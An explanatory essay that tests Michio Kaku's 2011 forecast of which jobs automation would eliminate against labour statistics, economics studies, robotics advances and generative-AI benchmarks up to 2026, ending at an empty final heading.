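# Michio Kaku's 2011 forecast of automation, jobs and "intellectual capitalism"

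## What did Kaku predict about jobs, and why?

*Physics of the Future*, a popular science book published in March 2011 by Michio Kaku, a theoretical physicist at the City College of New York, forecasts how technology will change daily life by 2100. In a chapter on wealth and work, Kaku predicts that repetitive jobs and the jobs of middlemen will disappear as machines improve. He expects jobs that call for recognising things in changing surroundings, or for judgement, creativity and leadership, to stay with people and flourish. He connects this to a wider change from an economy of raw materials and mass-produced goods to "intellectual capitalism", in which knowledge and creativity are the main source of wealth.

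Kaku is not a labour economist, and much of the book rests on his interviews with some 300 scientists. In April 2011 he told the American news programme Democracy Now! that every technology he wrote about already had a prototype. Prototypes are a reasonable basis for forecasting a driverless car or a contact lens that displays the internet, but they help much less with forecasting jobs. Predicting that a job will survive means predicting that nobody will build a machine to do it in time, and the lack of a prototype in 2011 is weak evidence about what will exist in 2050.

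Kaku divides each chapter into three rough periods: the near future (2000 to 2030), midcentury (2030 to 2070) and the far future (2070 to 2100). His jobs forecast is for midcentury, which has not begun. Employment figures from the 2020s can show whether the economy is moving in the direction he described, but not where it will end up. His premise about the limits of machines can be tested sooner. If machines can already do in 2026 what he thought they would still be unable to do at midcentury, his reasoning fails, whatever has happened to employment by then.

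### The two missing abilities

In the wealth chapter, Kaku starts from two abilities that he says machines lack, pattern recognition and common sense. By pattern recognition he means identifying objects and situations in surroundings that keep changing. In a 2017 talk to radiologists, which the Radiological Society of North America reported in *Imagining the Future* (2017), he said that a robot can see lines and squares but cannot recognise a table. His examples of common sense in the same talk were that water is wet and that mothers are older than their daughters. He argued that a computer does not know such things on its own, so somebody has to program them in.

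A machine can therefore do a job that consists of the same motions or entries every day, because a programmer can write them down as a fixed script. If the surroundings change from day to day, no script covers them, and the worker has to recognise what is there before acting. A job that depends on understanding what people want or what a situation means also needs common sense, which nobody in 2011 knew how to write down in full.

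Kaku uses "common sense" broadly, to cover creativity, humour, leadership and analysis as well as the knowledge that water is wet. The link between these is the idea that a joke or a novel only works if its author knows how people and the world behave. This is plausible, but much of the forecast depends on it. A machine might write a usable advertisement without understanding the world as a person does, which would put the copywriter's job at risk even if Kaku was right about common sense.

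His examples fall into four groups:

| | Jobs he expected to disappear | Jobs he expected to survive |
|---|---|---|
| **Manual work** | Assembly-line workers, for example in car and textile factories, because the motions repeat | Garbage collectors, police officers, construction workers, gardeners and plumbers, because no two sites, crimes, gardens or sinks are alike |
| **Office work** | Low-level agents, brokers, tellers and accountants, because they mostly pass on or record information | Artists, actors, writers, software authors, scientists, lawyers and leaders, because they supply creativity, judgement or analysis |

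Kaku predicted that automation would threaten some manual jobs and some office jobs while sparing others of both kinds, and that schooling would have little to do with which jobs were safe. A garbage collector, for example, would be safer than an accountant. On Democracy Now!, he raised the common belief that robots would wipe out all blue-collar jobs and said it was wrong.

Kaku's prediction about self-driving cars fits badly with this rule. In the same interview, he expected cars that "pretty much" drive themselves and said that Google was spending millions of dollars to perfect one within eight years. He explained the car mainly by its use of GPS, which provides its location and route. But a driver must also recognise pedestrians, roadworks and other cars in surroundings that never repeat exactly. This is the same kind of pattern recognition that is supposed to protect gardeners' jobs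 under Kaku's rule. If engineers could solve that problem for driving within a decade, it is not obvious why gardening or construction jobs should be safe until midcentury. The best available answer is that a gardener must also handle what he sees, with tools and in awkward places, but Kaku's rule leaves out this physical side of the work.

### How a middleman survives

Kaku argued that middlemen lose out because the internet lets buyers and sellers find each other directly. *How to be a billionaire* (2019), the software company SAS's summary of a talk he gave that year, describes the end point, which he called "perfect capitalism". Consumers would know everything about a product, and nobody could any longer earn a living from knowing a price that the customer does not.

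An occupation can still survive when its task is automated. Kaku's example on Democracy Now! was the stockbroker. People could already buy shares online, so a broker who only placed orders had nothing left to sell. Brokers had responded by offering experience and analysis, backed by a staff of analysts, and Kaku expected them to earn their living from that advice. The estate agent in his book survives in the same way, by adding advice to the listings that buyers can look up themselves.

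This point is sensible because a job is a bundle of tasks, and a worker who loses one task may keep the job by doing more of the others. But it also makes the forecast hard to test by headcount alone. A fall in the number of brokers could be explained by the loss of low-level ones, and a steady number by brokers moving into advice, both of which Kaku predicted. A better test would be whether fees for carrying out a transaction shrink while fees for advice hold up. It would also count against the forecast if software began to give the advice.

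### Arguments that do not depend on the technology

Kaku argues mostly on technical grounds that machines cannot do the work. He also gives social and legal reasons. Some buyers want to deal with a person, and a jury must consist of the defendant's peers, which excludes a machine no matter how well it reasons.

Unlike the technical reasons, these would still hold after a breakthrough in AI, but they protect far fewer people. The rule about juries protects the role of human jurors and perhaps that of the lawyers who address them, but most legal work never reaches a jury, and a client may not care who drafted the lease. Customers most want a human when the person is part of what they are buying, as with a stage actor. That preference does little to protect software authors, whose customers never meet them. Laws and tastes can also change, though for reasons that have little to do with computing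 power.

Kaku makes his technical claim in both a cautious and an absolute form. In the book, he writes of what AI cannot "yet" provide, which leaves room for progress. Weeks after publication, on Democracy Now!, he dropped the "yet" and listed films, books, television programmes, software, science and leadership as things that "cannot be done by robots, cannot be done by machines". For his midcentury forecast to hold, the two abilities must stay out of reach for decades, but not for ever. The book's chapter on AI is roughly consistent with this, as it places conscious machines in the far future, after 2070. However, consciousness is a much higher standard than the one that matters for employment, since a machine does not have to be conscious to keep accounts or recognise a garbage bag.

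In the interview Kaku also argued that farms and factories can mass-produce food and goods, making them cheaper every year, but nobody can mass-produce a brain, so mental work would stay scarce and valuable. He concluded that the problem for workers would be training, not access to increasingly cheap computers, and that countries therefore needed an education policy aimed at creativity and imagination. But anyone can copy software at almost no cost, so the scarcity argument holds only while software cannot do mental work, which the two-ability rule already had to establish.

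### The same idea in economics

The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had set out a similar rule, with sharper definitions, in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They called a task routine if a machine could carry it out by following explicit rules. They also separated manual tasks from cognitive ones, which produced a grid very close to Kaku's. Repetitive assembly is routine manual work, and record-keeping is routine cognitive work. Cleaning and truck driving are non-routine manual work, while legal writing, medical diagnosis and management are non-routine cognitive work.

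The three economists tested the idea on American data from 1960 to 1998. Computerisation went together with less routine work, both manual and cognitive, and more non-routine cognitive work. They estimated that the change in tasks could explain about 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. So there was good evidence for something like Kaku's rule when he wrote, but it came from computers that followed explicit instructions, and Kaku was applying the pattern to machines of 2030 to 2070.

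The 2003 study is also more precise about the winners. Computers made analysts and managers more productive, because cheaper computing helps people who interpret the results. The economists expected little effect, good or bad, on cleaners and drivers. Kaku's table lists both the plumber and the scientist as survivors, but on the economists' account they survive for different reasons, and only the scientist gains much from computers.

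In *The Future of Employment* (2013), published two years after Kaku's book, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne argued that machine learning had weakened the old boundary between routine and non-routine tasks, because a computer with enough data could learn patterns that no programmer had written down. Driverless cars were one of their main examples. Instead of asking whether a task was routine, they identified three remaining engineering bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on nine job characteristics, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. They estimated that about 47 per cent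 of American employment was at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two.

Frey and Osborne agree with Kaku about office work. They put the probability of automation at 98 per cent for bank tellers and 94 per cent for accountants and auditors, against about 4 per cent for lawyers and for writers. But they disagree with him about much manual work. They rate police patrol officers fairly safe at about 10 per cent and plumbers less so at 35, but refuse collectors are at 93 per cent, construction labourers at 88, and landscaping and groundskeeping workers at 95. Three of the five manual jobs that Kaku expected to do well are therefore among those Frey and Osborne thought most exposed. Their estimates extend expert opinion about 70 occupations to hundreds of others, and cover only what is technically possible, not whether an employer would find it worth the money. Still, the estimates show how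 much a forecast depends on assumptions about pattern recognition. Kaku thought a varied workplace would be too much for a robot, whereas Frey and Osborne thought the variety in many such workplaces was manageable.

### What Kaku has said since

Kaku has kept the core of the rule, but at the radiologists' meeting in 2017 he named a third weakness of robots, handling human interactions. He said they could not argue a legal case or understand morals and values. According to RSNA's report of the talk, he expected many AI systems to "aid humans, not replace them". The third weakness brings his list close to Frey and Osborne's, which includes social intelligence as a separate item.

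Kaku also conceded to the radiologists that if their job was to read x-rays every day, a robot might do it better, and said that their advantage lay in the hard cases that need intuition and experience. Reading an x-ray is skilled pattern recognition, the first of the abilities that machines were supposed to lack. His example of the table was also out of date. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), by Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft, had reported an image classifier that made slightly fewer errors than a human on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories of object, including dining tables. Labelling a photograph is easier than finding one's way around a cluttered room, so the result did not show that a robot could do a plumber's job, but Kaku could no longer use pattern recognition to separate human work from machine work.

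In the 2019 talk, Kaku again maintained that robots could not entirely replace skilled and semi-skilled workers, and he put semi-skilled manual labour first among the three types of work he thought had a future. According to SAS, he also expected a "RoboDoc" and a "RoboLawyer" to give out information almost for free. Lawyers who only answer standard questions would then be among the losers in his forecast, along with brokers who only place orders.

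In August 2023, about nine months after the chatbot ChatGPT was released to the public, Kaku told CNN that public anxiety about chatbots was misguided and that they would benefit society and increase productivity. He called them "glorified tape recorders" that splice together pieces of what people have put on the web and pass the result off as their own. He said they could not tell true from false and that a human would have to do that.

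This is the old argument from common sense, applied to a machine that can write the essays and scripts Kaku had expected only people to write. The complaint about truth bears directly on jobs, because checking the output is work that somebody has to do. The complaint about splicing concerns where the text comes from, which matters much less for jobs. An employer who wants a product description may accept a recombination of old ones if it reads well and costs almost nothing.

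## Did repetitive and middleman jobs disappear while manual trades survived?

In 2025 the manual trades that Kaku expected to survive were still large occupations in the United States. Among the jobs he expected to disappear, bank tellers had become much rarer, but there were more accountants than in 2011, and over a million people still sold property. Robots may have had little to do with these changes, because employment in an occupation can also fall when work moves abroad or customers go online, and rise when demand grows.

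### Accountants, brokers and agents

The table's 2011 figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, and its 2025 figures come from the later edition, *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. The Bureau estimates employment by asking households what work their members do. The table covers people whose jobs involve recording, passing on or advising on financial information, including the self-employed.

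| Occupation (thousands of people) | 2011 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 1,653 | 1,766 | +7% |
| Credit counsellors and loan officers | 326 | 352 | +8% |
| Insurance underwriters | 117 | 142 | +21% |
| Tax preparers | 110 | 134 | +22% |
| Personal financial advisers | 371 | 576 | +55% |
| All workers | 139,869 | 163,493 | +17% |

A government shutdown prevented the October 2025 survey, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that the 2025 averages are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. For the smaller occupations, a difference of a few thousand people means little.

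The forecast about accountants is the clearest miss so far. Their number grew more slowly than the workforce, which might be an early sign of decline. But Kaku expected low-level accountants to disappear, and in 2025 about 1.25 million Americans still worked as bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, the most repetitive jobs in the field. The Bureau counts these clerks separately from accountants.

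The growth in financial advisers fits Kaku's account of stockbrokers moving from taking orders to selling advice. By 2025 there were 199,000 sales agents for securities and other financial products, and almost three times as many personal financial advisers. But an ageing population with retirement savings to manage would also need more advisers, even if software had not taken over placing orders.

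Travel agents lost work in the way Kaku described, as customers began to book flights and hotels directly online, and there were 81,000 agents in 2025. But much of that work was lost before his book came out, so he was observing more than forecasting. Estate agents are a less clear case. About 1,065,000 people worked as estate agents or brokers in 2025, long after buyers could search listings themselves. Kaku allowed that agents could survive by giving advice, which buyers may need because most people buy a home too rarely to become good at it. But the number of agents also depends on the housing market, so it cannot confirm his explanation by itself.

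### Factories and building sites

The year 2011 is a misleading starting point for car workers and builders, because the recession of 2007 to 2009 had cut both industries deeply and two of the three big American carmakers had gone through bankruptcy. According to the Bureau's payroll figures, makers of vehicles and parts employed about 1 million people in 2007, about 700,000 in 2011 and about 1 million again in 2024. That is a large increase since 2011 but almost no change since 2007. Neither comparison shows repetitive car work disappearing, even though robots had been welding and painting car bodies for decades.

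The textile industry, Kaku's other example of factory work, did lose most of its American jobs, mainly because clothing companies moved production to countries with lower wages. Only about 92,000 people in the United States worked as sewing machine operators in 2025. Sewing is repetitive, so by Kaku's rule it should be easy to automate, but cloth stretches and folds as the machine handles it. Companies found it cheaper to move the work than to build a robot that could do it.

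Construction employed about 7.6 million people in 2007, 5.5 million in 2011 and more than 8 million in 2024. Here too, most of the rise since 2011 comes from a recovery in demand for buildings. Still, the trades Kaku named are not dying out. In the 2025 household survey, 2.38 million people worked as construction labourers, 1.11 million as landscapers and groundskeepers, 705,000 as police officers and 624,000 as plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters. Frey and Osborne had rated the first two groups among the most exposed to automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Twelve years later, Kaku's forecast for those two groups looks better than Frey and Osborne's.

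He also expected the surviving jobs to flourish, but pay data give that prediction less support. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), based on a survey of employers, construction and extraction workers earned an average of $65,360 a year in May 2025, below the national average of $69,770. Accountants, whom he expected to lose out, averaged $94,750.

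### Cash machines and bank tellers

Automating one task makes the whole service cheaper to provide. If demand then rises enough, the employer may need as many workers as before, and they will spend their time on the tasks the machine cannot do. The economist James Bessen examines the best-known case in his article *Toil and Technology*, which Conversable Economist (2015) summarises.

Cash machines took over the most repetitive part of a teller's work, handing out and taking in money. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose slightly, from 500,000 to 527,000, as Econlife (2015) reports from Bessen's article.

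Bessen's explanation is that branches became cheaper to run because they needed fewer tellers, so banks competed for customers by opening more of them. A branch in the average urban market needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, according to figures that the investment firm Finch Capital reproduces. The number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Tellers meanwhile spent less time counting notes and more time dealing with customers and selling them other services.

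These figures imply a slight fall in employment. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 people, while 143 branches with 13 tellers each employ 1,859, which is 7 per cent fewer. So new branches in the cities made up for most of the lost jobs. The national total covers a slightly different period and includes places outside the cities, which may explain why it differs. Governments were also loosening the rules on where banks could open branches, so cash machines do not account for all of the expansion.

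The growth in teller jobs continued for a few years. Full-time tellers rose from 274,000 in 2000 to 342,000 in 2007, according to the Bureau's household figures, which FRED republishes in its *Employed full time* series. Branch use then fell, from about 10,200 transactions a month at the median branch in 2007 to 7,600 in 2012. The number of American branches peaked in 2009. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025), in work for the Richmond Fed, describe a rapid decline after almost half a century of expansion and link the decline to technology. Fortune (2016) reported that banks were steering customers to digital tools and cutting tellers, although an executive at U.S. Bancorp said that small businesses still wanted branches for depositing cash, negotiating loans and getting advice.

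In 2025 the household survey found 224,000 full-time and part-time tellers, about a third fewer than the number of full-time tellers alone in 2007. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' separate count of jobs is higher, at 339,200, and the bureau expects it to fall by another 13 per cent by 2035.

The two technologies had opposite effects because cash machines made branches cheaper to run, which encouraged banks to open more, while online banking let customers stop visiting them. Banks have no use for tellers' remaining skills when branches are empty. Kaku was right about tellers, mostly for the reason he gave, since software now lets customers deal with their accounts directly. But anyone who tested his forecast against the first thirty years of cash machines would have concluded he was wrong. Occupations that look safe in 2026 could also decline later.

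### Why plumbers are still at work

Kaku expected plumbers to survive because machines could not recognise what was in front of them. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton cut the error rate in the annual ImageNet contest to about 15 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for the next best entry, and by 2015 machines had caught up with people on that test. If recognition had been the main obstacle to robots doing plumbing, the trade should have started to change soon afterwards. It did not, which weakens Kaku's explanation even though his prediction held.

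A better explanation is Moravec's paradox, an old observation in robotics. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing, grasping and balancing for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that people do not notice how difficult these skills are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

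Engineers may yet overcome the difficulties the paradox describes, and the half about perception is already dated. Robots' movement has improved more slowly, partly because developers lack data. They can train a language model on text from the web, but nobody has a comparable collection of recordings of how hard a hand presses when it tightens a pipe fitting. A plumber has to see a valve, but also do the harder work of reaching it behind other pipes, feeling whether the thread has caught and stopping before something cracks.

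### What robots could do in late 2026

Robots have been improving quickly at this physical work. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which could walk a humanoid robot across a room and have it tidy up. Its dexterity still lagged, according to *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026). In November the company released what *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) called its most capable vision-language-action model, a type that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements.

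In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, an Apollo 2 humanoid built by Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), noted that Google DeepMind had not disclosed how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line was moving.

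Picking loose brackets from a bin is the kind of factory work that Kaku expected to be automated first, but in 2026 its automation was still a proof of concept. The brackets lie differently each time, so a robot following a fixed script cannot pick them up. Many assembly-line jobs include an irregular step like this, which helps explain why carmakers still employ so many people.

Away from the production line, the same model's success rate varied widely by task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that it closed a toolbox lid in 93 per cent of attempts, up from zero for an earlier model, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75 per cent, up from 29, and swept rubbish into a dustpan with a brush in 52 per cent, up from zero. These are large gains over one generation of models, and they make it risky to assume that dexterity will protect manual workers until midcentury. But a robot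 that fails at sweeping about half the time is still too unreliable to replace a cleaner.

Even a 96 per cent success rate is low for a trade. If a repair takes ten independent steps and a robot gets each one right 96 per cent of the time, it completes the repair only about two times in three. A worker standing near a production line can put a dropped bracket back, but a failed step in a customer's bathroom may flood the floor, and sending a person to watch the robot removes most of the saving.

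Cost is an obstacle as well as reliability. A carmaker can spread the price of a robot and its installation over thousands of identical shifts. A plumbing firm would need a machine that could climb stairs, fit under a sink and cope with earlier repairs, all for less than it costs to employ a plumber. Varied workplaces do protect manual workers, as Kaku said, but mainly because they make robots clumsy, unreliable and expensive.

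### Driverless cars, refuse trucks and bricklaying machines

Driving, unlike plumbing, demands a lot of recognition but almost no dexterity. A car only has to steer, speed up and brake, and it should never touch anything. If dexterity is the main obstacle, driving should be automated well before plumbing, and it has been. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project that Kaku mentioned in 2011, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. By the company's own analysis, its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

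Waymo's cars still run only in areas the company has mapped in detail, and remote staff guide them when they get stuck in unusual situations. The company opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, about a year later than Kaku's eight-year estimate. Driving has not yet disappeared as an occupation. In 2025, about 575,000 Americans worked as taxi drivers and about 3.6 million as truck drivers or delivery sales workers.

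Many American towns now collect refuse with trucks that have a mechanical arm, which grips a bin at the kerb, lifts it and empties it while the driver stays in the cab. One person can cover a route that used to need a crew of two or three. The arm works because the town gives every household the same type of bin and tells people where to put it. Kaku assumed garbage collectors were safe because their surroundings kept changing, but a town can make those surroundings more regular, so the machine needs much less pattern recognition.

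Builders can also adapt some of their work to suit machines. SAM100, a bricklaying robot from the American company Construction Robotics, lays bricks along straight stretches of wall, while masons set it up, finish the mortar joints and build the corners. Builders can also have whole bathrooms or wall sections made in a factory, where conditions stay constant. Repairs offer much less scope for this because owners won't rebuild an old house to suit a robot. A plumber who mends pipes in existing homes is therefore probably safer from automation than a labourer on a large new site, although Kaku put both in the same group.

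## Has generative AI taken the creative and professional work he thought safe?

Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request, can now do a good part of the creative and professional work that Kaku thought safe from automation. Most people who do that work still have their jobs. American payroll data showed no widespread job losses up to June 2026, but employers had been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

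### Common sense and eyesight

Language models learn much of their common sense from text, whereas Kaku expected programmers to enter it fact by fact. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, to find out what models still get wrong. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them.

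The researchers grouped the questions into families of four close variants. They started each family from a question that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots. Even so, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on repeated tries. An employer can accept that in a first draft, but one error in a contract or a set of accounts can cost more than the draft saved, so somebody has to check everything.

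Vision accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found that models struggle with vision. It tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, and the best model answered only 65.6 per cent correctly within three attempts.

Models now have most of the everyday knowledge Kaku called common sense, one of the two abilities he said machines lacked. They have made less progress on the other, visual recognition, and still make mistakes when they have to count objects or pick out details in a scene. These weaknesses give some protection to a building inspector but little to a novelist or a lawyer, who work mainly with words.

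### Whole projects for paying clients

Doing a job involves much more than answering a question. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure the difference with 240 projects already completed by professionals, mostly freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

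An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 per cent, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for that model's successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

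Better models explain only part of this rise. For the July round, the testers added a second agent that played a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it found no more faults or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, against $50 for the other models. If it had spent the full $150 every time and had 16 per cent of its projects accepted, each accepted project would have cost about $930, against an average of $633 when a person did the work. It was therefore not obviously cheaper than hiring a person. At an acceptance rate of 41 per cent and the same budget, the cost would fall to about $360.

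The index also leaves out projects that require physical work or conversation with the client. Finding out what a client wants is a large part of many creative jobs, but in these projects it is already written in the brief. Still, a client who can write a clear brief could now hand about four in ten projects to AI, up from one in forty a year earlier.

AI models look less capable when tested on a single employer's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes giving models some of the regular tasks of staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the technology. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the two leading models met 65 per cent of the marking criteria on average. A report that meets two-thirds of the criteria may still be unusable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that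 none of the six models tested in November reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Software has changed the most. Kaku said that writing it needs a person with pencil and paper. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), citing the company's share prospectus, reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code contributions at Anthropic in September 2026. Code output per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The amount of code is a poor measure of its value, and Anthropic has more reason than most employers to use Claude because it sells it. Still, the 90 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that programming is too creative to automate. Anthropic's engineers still direct the development and decide what to build, but they no longer write most of the code.

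### Writing, music and faces

Kaku claimed that computers cannot originate art that moves people. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon came close to testing this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). Writers with postgraduate training and three leading AI models produced passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and 159 readers, some of them experts, chose between the human and AI versions in blind comparisons.

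When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while ordinary readers were divided. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and the experts' preference reversed. For writing quality, the odds ratio in favour of AI rose from 0.13 to 1.87, where 1 means no preference. The extra training cost a median of $81 per author and removed the clichés that had made the AI writing recognisable.

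The machine wrote short passages rather than a novel, and it needed an author to imitate, which fits Kaku's remark about tape recorders. But much paid writing consists of short pieces in a style that someone else has set.

Listeners also struggle to tell AI music from human music. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer published an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries. Each listened to two AI songs and one human song, and 97 per cent failed to identify them correctly. Three songs are too few to show that AI can match the best musicians, and people who can't identify an AI song may still not be moved by it. The result matters more for background music, where the listener may never ask who made it.

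Kaku also said that computers could not render a convincing human face. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid tested this with photographs in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022). Their 315 participants sorted real faces from synthetic ones with 48 per cent accuracy, about the same as guessing. So this claim failed within eleven years, at least for still pictures. An actor must also move, speak and respond to other actors for the length of a film, which is much harder to fake.

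### Do clients, audiences and courts still want a person?

Persuasion is a measurable part of the human interaction that Kaku thought robots handled badly. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A machine that can do this has the skill to make a sales pitch or a legal argument, though people may still refuse to deal with it.

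Audiences say they care whether music is made by AI. In the Deezer survey, 80 per cent wanted services to label music made entirely by AI. This preference can protect musicians only if listeners know what they are hearing, and they cannot tell by ear. A concert audience can see the performer, but someone playing a sleep playlist depends on the label.

Courts have been stricter. In March 2025, judges in a New York appeals court stopped a man representing himself in an employment dispute from using an AI-generated avatar to present his argument. Two years earlier, a federal judge in the same city had fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The rules hold a human responsible for what is submitted to the court but don't require a human to draft it, so one lawyer who checks and signs could replace several who used to research and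 write.

### Fewer first jobs

Employment data show less disruption than the capability tests suggest. The fullest American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a language model could do or speed up.

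Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 per cent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had grown as it did in the others. This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

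This gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, since departures from exposed jobs have not increased. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment has been flat or rising, especially among older workers, in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in 2022, which made expansion more expensive, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. To test such explanations, the researchers compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while adjusting for other differences between them. The table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the data since 2018, with approximate 95 per cent ranges calculated from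 the published standard errors.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, an earlier reply to critics, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) pointed out that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be among the least exposed to AI. They also acknowledged that their measure of sensitivity is coarse and does not distinguish young workers from old.

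Education is a more serious rival explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap and leaves a range of estimates that includes zero. The market for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Alternatively, AI may do the kind of work graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. A similar gap among jobs that do not require a degree favours the second explanation but does not prove it.

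The timing also suggests that AI did not cause the whole decline. Young people's employment in exposed jobs began to slip soon after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms could have reorganised around it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared workers within the same firm at the same time, so that a general hiring freeze would not distort the result. In this comparison, the decline becomes clear only in 2024, and they accept that other factors caused at least part of the earlier fall.

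Denmark has better data on who uses AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including journalists, legal professionals and software developers, all of whom Kaku had expected to be safe. The researchers compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent in either direction.

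Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations as in the United States, but firms that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young workers more than other firms had. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline. However, the records end in December 2024, before most of the progress on the Remote Labor Index. Comparing adopters with non-adopters also misses any effect common to both groups. For example, a firm that has not yet bought the software may leave a junior post empty because it expects to buy it.

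AI has probably reduced hiring of young workers since 2024, but nobody has yet measured the size of the effect well. Neither country's records support the larger claim that AI has emptied the professions Kaku thought safe.

### Freelance writers and illustrators

Generative AI should affect freelancers sooner than employees, because a client can stop commissioning work without dismissing anyone. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied about 1.4 million job posts on a large freelancing platform from July 2021 to July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing, coding and similar work had fallen by 21 per cent relative to posts for work that relied more on manual skills. After image generators appeared, posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent.

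The remaining job posts for writing and coding were more complex and paid better, but there were fewer of them, so more freelancers competed for each one. Kaku's stockbrokers had also moved away from simple work, but he had not expected writers and artists to need to do the same.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, reports larger budgets and more hours for freelance projects that involve AI. Both companies gain if clients believe that AI creates work for freelancers. The finding is still plausible, since somebody has to combine the tools and check the results. But larger budgets for AI projects do little to help an illustrator whose client no longer needs drawings.

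### Kaku's entry-level forecast

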